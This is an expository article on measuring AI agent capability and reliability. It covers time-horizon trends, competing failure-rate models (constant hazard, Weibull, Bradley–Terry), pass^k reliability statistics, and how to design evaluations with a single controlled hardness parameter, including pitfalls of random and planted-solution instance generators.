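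*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved nearly everything in the test.

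Since May 2026, METR has warned that its existing tasks cannot give reliable horizons above 16 hours. The human times for its long tasks are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

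In November 2026 METR published results on new tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some depend on judgement. Models did worse on the judgement tasks than on coding. One judgement task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

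### Constant hazard and its replacement

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that the compounding formula explains METR's data. In this account, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. If the horizon is two hours, the agent completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. A task with many steps, any of which could end the attempt, would behave this way.

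If the hazard is constant, as proposed, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's figure as 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Both models failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would imply.

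In February 2026 the proposal's own author gave it up. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival times. With a 50% horizon of h, it can be written as

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, declines as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, usually around 0.6. For people attempting the same tasks, k was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but k hardly changed.

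*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task. Bradley–Terry scores predict the winner of a contest from the two sides' ratings, as in chess. If the agent's score is its horizon h and the task's score is its length t, the agent succeeds with probability h / (h + t). This model doesn't assume a sequence of steps, but it fits the data about as well as one with a constant hazard.

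The table shows what each formula implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Formula | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1 min 44 s | 39 min | 6.6 hours |
| Bradley–Terry | 1 min 13 s | 30 min | 18 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 s | 18 min | 15 hours |

All three agree at 50% by construction and disagree most at 99%, the success rate that matters most to anyone who needs a reliable agent. More data of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement. Ord reports that a logistic curve of METR's type fits slightly better than the Weibull distribution, although their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

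METR's data record whether each run succeeded, not when it failed, so the declining hazard is inferred by comparing tasks of different lengths. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same decline. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people evidently leaves out much of what makes it hard for the model.

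Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured this mismatch by reanalysing METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They let the data determine how difficulty for models rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed almost in a straight line. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

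The flat stretch is a problem for all the formulas above. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 90% of 2-minute tasks would complete 21% of 30-minute tasks. With k = 0.6, it would complete 59%. If difficulty is nearly flat over that range, the true decline must be smaller than either calculation predicts.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that a single steepness b for all models predicted held-out results better than a separate b for each model on 11 of 12 measures. Better models therefore fail at longer tasks, but their success rate does not fall more abruptly per doubling of task length. The decline is also gradual. A logistic curve through GPT-5's two horizons passes 90% success at about 9 minutes and 10% at about 34 hours, a ratio of about 220, whereas a constant hazard would give a ratio of 22.

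METR's data thus show no sign of a general abrupt collapse. But they average over tasks that differ in many ways besides length, and averaging many collapses that occur at different points produces a smooth decline. Finding an abrupt collapse in one kind of task requires an experiment that changes one property at a time.

### Success from two to sixteen steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps directly and analysed 10,664 runs of nine models on four kinds of task. A task's horizon here is the number of dependent steps the agent must get right, which differs from METR's definition. Three kinds were tracking account balances, following a changing variable and editing a string. In the fourth, ToolQA, the model had to follow a hidden chain of nodes with a tool that revealed one link at a time, so it could not plan the route in advance.

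Mittal concludes that success follows the compounding formula, which fitted better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In the other eight, success stayed near perfect up to a certain length and then dropped. The ToolQA results for the larger models look more like these eight.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
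| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 80 points when the chain doubled from four steps to eight, and Qwen2.5 72B's fell by 74 points between eight and 16. With a constant hazard per step, doubling the chain can lower success by at most 25 points. Every score in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per cell. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's 15 successes out of 15 at four steps make a true rate below about 82% unlikely. With a constant hazard, a rate of 82% at four steps would become 67% at eight, far above the 20% it scored. So on this task, success fell faster for at least some models than steady accumulation of error can explain. Qwen2.5 7B did better at 16 steps than at four, which suggests that something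 besides chain length also affected success.

Another of Mittal's conclusions, that the hazard rises during a run, does not follow from the study's numbers. It is based on average accuracy per step, which fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But this average includes steps after the first error, and the study also found that agents rarely recovered from one. Accuracy per step would therefore fall even if the hazard were constant. With a 5% hazard, 30 steps and no recovery, it would be 76% in the first ten steps and 27% in the last ten. To measure the hazard at a given step, one has to count only the runs with no earlier errors.

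The study's forecasts for longer tasks don't match its mean reliability per step. Mittal gives a mean of 0.61 and predicts 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but the compounding formula gives 2% at 8 steps and essentially zero at 100. The published forecasts could be averages over many combinations of model and task. If about a quarter of these had almost perfect reliability, the average would level off near 24%, and nobody could use it to predict what a particular agent will do.

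Comparing ways to present the same operations is more informative. Success fell more steeply with the number of operations when the model saw only a shortened history than when it saw the full conversation. When the model received all the operations in a single message, success started lower but fell at about the same rate as with the full conversation. Mittal infers that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. But the shortened history removed information that the model might have needed, so the first comparison does not show that a long context is harmless. It suggests that cutting an agent's history to save money can make the agent less reliable.

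### State size and state dependency

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, argue that agents fail abruptly because they can keep track of only a limited amount. Their experiments vary two hardness parameters, state size (the number of things the agent has to track) and state dependency (the number of conditions that link those things to the actions it may take).

They built three simulated environments in which a program tracks the true state after every action. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots in a required order. In GraphNav, it looks for a route through rooms whose doors may depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls a series of tools, each of which needs the outputs of earlier ones.

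The agent makes three calls to a language model at each step. The first reads a structured record of the world and picks an action. The second updates the record after seeing the result. The third checks whether the action was valid, but cannot change it. Because the record has a fixed format, Song and Cai could compare it with the true state at every step.

The main grid has four state sizes (5, 10, 20 and 40) and four levels of dependency (1, 2, 4 and 6). Song and Cai ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 task instances in each of the 16 cells, with a limit of 40 steps. They counted a drop between neighbouring cells as a cliff only if they had statistical evidence, at the 1% level, that the true drop was larger than 30 points. With 100 runs per cell, that requires an observed drop of more than about 40 points.

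In StatefulPuzzle, Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5. At size 10 its success depended on the level of dependency, and at sizes 20 and 40 it never succeeded. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, but its success declined at somewhat larger sizes. In GraphNav, size and dependency both affected success, so an agent could handle a larger state if fewer conditions applied. ToolDAG was harder, and dependency lowered success even at size 5. In separate tests, the number of steps allowed and how the agent observed the world also affected success, but the number of available actions had no clear effect.

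Song and Cai then scanned state size in smaller steps, with dependency fixed at 1, to locate each model's transition.

| Model | State size at the transition |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.94 |
| GPT-4o | 15.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, lasted longer than GPT-4o, so the table does not support Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models reach the boundary later. An evaluator could not have predicted the order from the models' general ability. As Song and Cai acknowledge, the boundary depends on both the model and the scaffold, so another way of keeping the record could move it.

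### Losing track before acting wrongly

Song and Cai also asked which goes wrong first, the agent's record of the state or its actions. They recorded the step at which the record's agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window, first fell below one half, and compared it with the step at which the agent first tried an invalid action. The comparison used failed runs near the transition that contained both events.

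| Environment | Model | Runs | State lost first | Same step | Invalid action first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| StatefulPuzzle | GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| GraphNav | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| GraphNav | GPT-4o-mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| ToolDAG | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| ToolDAG | GPT-4o-mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

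The median lead was two steps in all six cases. For Haiku 4.5 in StatefulPuzzle, average agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 68%, then 51%, then 39% at the action.

This order is partly built into the agent, which chooses actions by reading the record, so a wrong record tends to produce wrong actions. The finding is still useful because it suggests that checking the record could catch a failing run before the agent does anything invalid. It is uncertain how well this would work. The analysis covers only failed runs, so it gives no rate of false alarms, and a check that also flags many successful runs would be of little use. Two steps also leave little time to react, and outside a simulator there is often no true state to compare the record with.

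### What the collapse rules out

Song and Cai contrast their account with gradual accumulation of error, which they say should make success decline smoothly. Their data rule out the simplest version of gradual accumulation, in which each item in the state adds the same independent risk of failure. Under that version, the success rate at size 20 would be the rate at size 5 raised to the fourth power. Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all 100 runs of a cell at size 5, so its true success rate there was probably at least 97%, which predicts a rate of at least about 89% at size 20. It succeeded in none of the runs at size 20.

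The sizes in the main grid double at each step, which makes any decline look steeper. But with a constant hazard per item, doubling the size can lower the success rate by at most 25 points. The test required a drop of more than 30, so a constant hazard cannot explain a decline that meets it.

The choice of environment is a more serious concern. Before the main experiment, Song and Cai ran a pilot with ten runs per level. They selected an environment for the confirmatory tests only if success changed steadily with dependency, both models showed the same trend, and each model's success rate fell by at least 20 points (two runs) between neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle qualified. Because the selection favoured sharp drops, the results can't show how common such drops are. The other two environments also went from success to failure, though the boundary was less distinct in GraphNav,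 so the selection is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

The 40-step limit could also contribute. It stayed the same as the state grew, so if larger tasks needed more actions, some runs may have failed because they ran out of steps, like the solvers that ran out of budget.

The results are compatible with an error rate that rises smoothly as the state grows. In the invented example below, a run takes 40 steps, and the chance of a fatal error at each step rises with the fifth power of state size.

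| State size | Error per step | Success over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 88% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 73% |
| 14 | 1.7% | 50% |
| 16 | 3.3% | 26% |
| 18 | 6.0% | 8% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 1.3% |

On a grid of 5, 10 and 20, this agent's success rate would go from 99.6% to 88% to 1.3%, easily passing the test for a cliff, even though the agent has no capacity limit at which its performance suddenly collapses. Its error rate per step rises from very small to moderate, and compounding over 40 steps makes failure nearly certain.

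To tell the two accounts apart, an evaluator would have to measure the error rate itself at many closely spaced sizes, using only runs that have not yet gone wrong. A capacity limit should make the error rate jump at a particular size. Without one, the error rate should climb steadily, and the transition point should move to smaller sizes when tasks need more steps. In the example above, doubling the run to 80 steps would move the transition point from size 14 to about 12.

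## Success once and success every time

An agent that completes half the tasks at some hardness setting might solve the same half on every attempt, or it might have an even chance on each task. Its success rate is 50% either way, so an evaluator has to run the agent several times on each task to distinguish the two cases.

### Capability and reliability

Capability here means success on one attempt, and reliability means success on every attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same definitions.

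The usual measure of reliability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k repeated attempts at the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, its pass^k is pᵏ, and its pass^k on a benchmark is the average of pᵏ over all tasks. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

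An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from n runs, of which c succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs, so the formula gives the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. With five successes in six runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

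### Two mixtures with the same average

| | Fixed split: half the tasks always fail | Coin toss: every task fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Success on both of two attempts | 50% | 25% |
| Success on all eight attempts (pass^8) | 50% | 0.4% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | 50% | 99.6% |
| Two attempts at the same task disagree | never | half the time |

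If the average success rate across tasks is m, pass^k is lowest, at mᵏ, when every task has the same success rate. It is highest, at m, when the model either always succeeds or always fails on each task.

Both mixtures can occur at a transition point, where the success rate is 50% by definition. In the earlier example, half of the 400-variable formulas needed more than the solver's limit of 2²⁰ branches. A solver that makes the same choices on every run would always fail on the same half, while one that makes random choices could solve many of the formulas on some runs.

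Retrying helps when success on each task varies randomly between attempts, just as restarts help solvers, provided something can check which attempt succeeded. It doesn't help when the model always solves some tasks and always fails the others, but a company could then send the failing tasks to a person if it could recognise them in advance.

The mixture of tasks also determines where the success curve for repeated attempts falls. If every task is either always solved or never solved, the curve for eight successes in a row (pass^8) is the same as the curve for one. If all tasks at a setting are equally uncertain, pass^8 is 50% where success on one attempt is about 92%, so the transition point for reliability comes at an easier setting than the one for capability.

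### How many repeats and how many tasks

Two runs per task are enough to distinguish an agent that always gets the same result on a given task from one whose results are coin tosses. If every task were a coin toss, the chance that both runs agreed on all of 20 tasks would be about one in a million. It takes many more runs to show that an agent almost never fails. An agent that succeeds on all 20 runs of a task could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

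Extra runs cannot replace extra tasks, however. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty in an average success rate into differences between tasks and variation between runs. For M randomly drawn tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average is

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of p across tasks and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single run's outcome. With 100 tasks and one run each, the standard error is 5 points for both mixtures. With eight runs each, it falls to 1.8 points for coin tosses but stays at 5 for a fixed split, where repeating a task gives no new information. An evaluator who wants to know the success rate at a hardness setting, and not just on the formulas already drawn, therefore needs fresh instances as well as repeats.

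### Real agents between the extremes

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked whether each attempt left the company's records in the correct state.

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
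| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B is close to the 50% case. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so it always failed on about 11%. It always succeeded on 10.9% and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at every task had independently had a 51.7% chance of success, the model would have solved about two tasks in a million on all 20 attempts. The 10.9% figure is probably slightly too high. It does not correspond to a whole number of tasks, which suggests that it comes from the shortcut described above.

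Two agents with equal success rates can also differ in reliability, and which one looks better can depend on how many attempts must succeed. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of one small model on recordings of a stronger model's work, cut off at different lengths. They then gave each version eight attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. The version trained on recordings of up to about 12,000 tokens succeeded 111 times, and the version trained on up to about 16,000 tokens succeeded 110 times. The 12,000-token version solved more tasks at least once (29 against 26) and more on all eight attempts (6 against 4), but the 16,000-token version solved more on at least four attempts (14 against 13). These gaps are small, so the example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for ranking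 the two versions.

### Humanity's First Exam

Repeating a single prompt does not show whether a model would also solve a slightly different version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency across both repeats and variants, using questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that change, for example, the names or the layout. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

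The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a family of four prompts counted only if a model succeeded on all four attempts at each prompt, their average fell to 85.8%. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time, so the failures must be concentrated on certain prompts.

GPT-6.2 Astra almost always got the same result on all four tries at a prompt. It succeeded on 97.8% of single tries, at least once in four tries on 97.9% of prompts, and all four times on 97.5%. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest from prompts it sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

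Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, and it would have been 77.4% if its failures on the four prompts had been independent. But different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed a particular variant, which had 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. An evaluator who repeats one version of a task many times could therefore miss a failure that a close variant would reliably reveal.

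The scores also depended on how much reasoning the models did. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Visual errors caused 73% of all wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. The prompts are also single questions, so the results do not measure how an agent's consistency changes over a long task.

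### Reliability as tasks get longer

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) studied that question with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four classes by how long a person would need, and ran 10 open models three times on each task with each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 episodes. With the standard scaffold, average success on one attempt fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones. The other scaffold, which let agents save notes, did not improve any model's results on the longer tasks.

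They also gave partial credit, weighting each part of a task by its importance. In one software task, finding the cause of a slow database query was worth 0.25 and fixing it was worth 0.35.

| Partial-credit score | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

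The amount of work the agent has to do may explain much of the difference between the domains. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

Khanal and colleagues report that rankings by capability and by reliability diverge. However, their reliability ranking uses success on one attempt at very long tasks, not pass^k, so they are comparing capability on short and very long tasks. The rankings are also fairly similar, with a correlation of about 0.8 and the same four models at the top. The clearest difference is lower in the rankings, where Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B each succeeded on about 75% of short tasks, but Llama succeeded on 55% of very long ones and Qwen3 on 34%.

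Another of the paper's measures is the variance in success between tasks in the two longer classes, divided by the variance in the two shorter ones. This ratio was highest for the four best models, and the paper calls it a signature of capability. But it mostly follows from the average success rates, because an all-or-nothing outcome with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). Qwen3 32B's averages of 72.7% on the shorter tasks and 48.8% on the longer ones imply a ratio of 1.26, which is the reported value. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a model that always solves some tasks in a class and always fails the others from one that has the same chance of success on every task in the class.

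### Measuring breakdowns

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent starts looping, contradicting itself or inventing tool results. They measure the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, which is 0 bits if all five use the same tool and 2.32 bits if all five use different ones. They record a meltdown when entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

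Five calls to three different tools give at most 1.52 bits, and five calls to four tools give 1.92. The threshold therefore flags any run that uses at least four different tools within five calls after a less varied stretch. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs a test could trigger it while working normally. An agent stuck in a loop with one tool scores 0 and never triggers it. The test program stopped runs that repeated an identical call three times within six steps, which removed some loops.

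On very long tasks, the measure flagged 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models, but almost none by the weaker models. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes degenerate into repeated calls. But repeated calls to the same tool lower entropy, so the flags may only show that these models use a wider variety of tools. Settling this would require comparing the flags with human-labelled runs, which Khanal and colleagues left to future work.

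### Do correlated errors explain the decline?

At a fixed average error rate, success falls more slowly when errors are correlated than when they are independent, as the earlier two-step example showed. Khanal and colleagues conclude that it falls faster, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more. Their mathematical argument, however, shows only that correlation increases the spread in the number of errors.

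Their data do not show a generally faster decline either. They treat a long task as equivalent to four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so it should succeed on 33% of long ones if errors are independent. It succeeded on only 22%, which they cite as evidence of a faster decline. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, succeeded on 63% rather than the predicted 30%.

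They also found that 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs on short tasks ended before completing the first part of the task, compared with 25% on very long ones. They see this as a sign of correlated errors, but it fits better with long tasks being harder from the start.

### Broader definitions of reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet transfer to agents, because people have not agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or under what conditions it will work. They propose twelve working measures in four groups instead:

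- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

Their measure of consistent results is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. With many runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest, and 0 if its result on every task is a coin toss. They ran each task only five times, so coin tosses would score about 0.2 on average. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Pass^k has the opposite limitation, since a low value can come from consistent failure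 or from inconsistent success.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers turned off random sampling of the models' outputs where possible, so agents that run with sampling may be less consistent than these results suggest.

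For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three difficulty levels, rather than dipping at the middle level, where an agent is most likely to be uncertain. This could mean that results at the middle level were closer to a fixed split, with some tasks solved on every run and others on none, than to chance on each task. But three broad levels are too few to locate a transition. An evaluator would need finer steps in difficulty, with repeated runs on the same instances at each step.

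## How to build an evaluation with a controlled hardness parameter

Suppose a courier company is considering an agent to route its electric vans. Each van leaves the depot with a fixed charge and cannot recharge until evening, so a wasteful drive in the morning can leave too little charge to reach the last customers. The company wants to know how little spare charge the agent can handle before its routes start to fail. To measure this, an evaluator needs tasks that differ only in the amount of spare charge.

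### Choosing the task

The task should have the same structure as the job the agent will do, because an agent's limit on one kind of problem poorly predicts its limit on another. *BeyondBench* covers 44 kinds of task. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* covers nine puzzles and found that better performance on one family did not carry over to others.

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to find the relevant structure. Twenty annotators with planning experience went through real planning work, such as shift rotas and power dispatch, and noted the actions, resources, time windows and dependencies that recurred.

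The important elements of the courier's case are a resource that runs down and choices the agent cannot take back. A random 3-SAT formula would be easier to generate, but it has neither. In the test task, a van starts at a depot and has to visit 12 customers once each, in any order. The agent gets a table of the charge needed to drive between any two places. It also has a tool that drives the van to one customer and reports the remaining charge.

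### Choosing one parameter

Planning researchers already have a parameter for this kind of task. Nakhost, Hoffmann and Müller point out in *Resource-Constrained Planning* that what matters is how far the initial supply of a resource exceeds the minimum need. They measure this with a number C, which is close to 1 when the resource is scarce. They control C directly in their benchmark suite and compare planners as it changes.

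The courier evaluation can use the same idea, where higher levels are harder. At level x, the van has (20 − x)% more charge than the minimum needed for a complete route, so the surplus is 20% at level 0, 6% at level 14 and 1% at level 19. Only one number in the prompt changes between levels. The map, the wording and the number of drives (always 12) stay the same, so they can't explain a fall in the success rate.

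*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) applies the same principle to plan length. Models have to find a way through a maze with locked doors. In the main experiment, every maze is 40 by 40 cells with two keys, and only the length of the required path varies.

Many benchmarks vary several features at once. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, grade grid puzzles with a weighted score that combines grid size, number of rules, rule density and other features. Such a score can sort puzzles roughly by difficulty, but it cannot show which feature made a model fail.

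The evaluator also has to check that raising the parameter makes the task harder. *BeyondBench* tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model on cryptarithmetic puzzles, in which letters stand for digits in a sum. The model's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, possibly because longer words also give more clues.

Simple scripts are an easy way to check an agent's results. For example, a script could always drive to the unvisited customer that takes the least charge to reach. It should finish some routes when there is plenty of spare charge and very few when there is little. If the agent's success curve looks the same as the script's, the agent may not be planning ahead at all. Kaesberg and colleagues compared their models with random moves, a standard search algorithm and people. People solved 98% of the puzzles, while the best model solved 16%.

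### Generating and checking instances

Fresh instances prevent a model from scoring well by remembering published answers, but the model can still practise on other problems from the same generator. *BeyondBench* trained five models on 66,000 of its problems and tested them on new ones. Scores rose by 27–38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10–15% on the hard ones. An evaluator who publishes a generator should therefore expect later models to have trained on its output.

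For each courier map, the evaluator draws the charge costs at random and computes the cheapest route exactly. The courier could visit the customers in about 479 million different orders, but a program doesn't have to list them all. For each set of customers, it only needs the cheapest way to visit them all and finish at each possible last customer, which makes about 25,000 cases.

Generated tasks need this kind of check. When annotators audited a batch of *PlanningBench* tasks, 13.85% had errors that required a correction to the source material. Filtering can also distort the difficulty levels. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) grades planning tasks by number of objects, from 1 to 40, and keeps only those that a planner can verify. If the planner runs out of time on the hardest large tasks, the filter removes them and the top level becomes easier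 than intended. The courier evaluation avoids this problem because the exact method works on every map.

### Random problems that become trivial

Some generators produce sensible small problems but trivial large ones. *Randomness and Structure* (Gomes and Walsh, 2006) describes this flaw in four standard models of random constraint problems, where each constraint forbids some pairs of values for two variables.

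Suppose each variable has three possible values and each constraint forbids three of the nine pairs, chosen at random. For any given value and constraint, there is a 1 in 84 chance that the forbidden pairs are exactly the three containing that value, which rules it out. A variable with three constraints then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all three of its values. That hardly matters in a problem with 50 variables, but a large enough problem almost surely contains such a variable, and a simple consistency check finds it without any search. If each constraint forbids only two pairs, no single constraint can rule out a value.

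A generator can prevent the flaw by ensuring that every value has at least one permitted partner in every constraint. Even then, if each constraint forbids more pairs than a variable has values, problems can contain small unsolvable parts that are easy to find, according to *Consistency and Random Constraint Satisfaction Models* (2011). The random planning tasks that Rintanen criticised had a similar flaw.

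The courier maps would have this problem if the evaluator made them harder by deleting roads at random. With an average of four roads per place, about 9% of maps with 12 customers and about 82% of maps with 100 would include at least one customer with no road. An agent could recognise these maps as impossible without searching. The evaluator avoids this by keeping every road and changing only the charge. For other tasks, the evaluator can run every unsolvable instance through a check that does no search. If the check proves most of them unsolvable, those instances are not testing search.

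### Planted solutions

An evaluator can guarantee that every instance is solvable by planting a solution, which means choosing the solution first and building the problem around it, but this can make the instances easier. *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances* (Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues, 2000) reports that local search solves planted 3-SAT formulas much more easily than random formulas of the same size that a complete solver has confirmed as satisfiable.

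One reason is that the formula contains hints about the planted solution. Suppose that solution makes every variable true. The generator then rejects only clauses in which all three literals are negated. The seven remaining patterns of negation contain 12 plain literals and 9 negated ones, so about 57% of the literals in the formula agree with the planted solution. A solver that gives each variable its more common sign therefore starts closer to that solution than one that guesses at random.

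*Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* removes the hint in the literals' signs by giving a clause a weight of qᵗ, where t is the number of its literals that agree with the planted solution and q is less than 1. At q = 0.618, exactly half of the literals agree, and at lower values the signs point away from the solution. *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* balances the signs by planting two opposite solutions. Its analysis suggested that local search would move around at random until it found a solution by chance, but Gomes and Walsh report that local search solves these formulas easily.

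Planted formulas are still hard for some methods. Bulatov and Skvortsov (2008) showed in *Phase transition for Local Search on planted SAT* that the most basic kind of local search almost surely fails on large planted formulas with a density below (7/6) ln n, which is about 8 for 1,000 variables.

For some problems, a generator can produce solvable instances without this bias. Achlioptas and colleagues draw a random complete Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, and erase some of its cells, so the puzzle always has a solution. The share of erased cells is the hardness parameter. The puzzles were hardest for both backtracking and local search at an intermediate share, where the backbone shrinks abruptly from nearly all the variables to almost none. *A Simple Model to Generate Hard Satisfiable Instances* describes a family of constraint problems in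 which planted instances are about as hard as unplanted ones.

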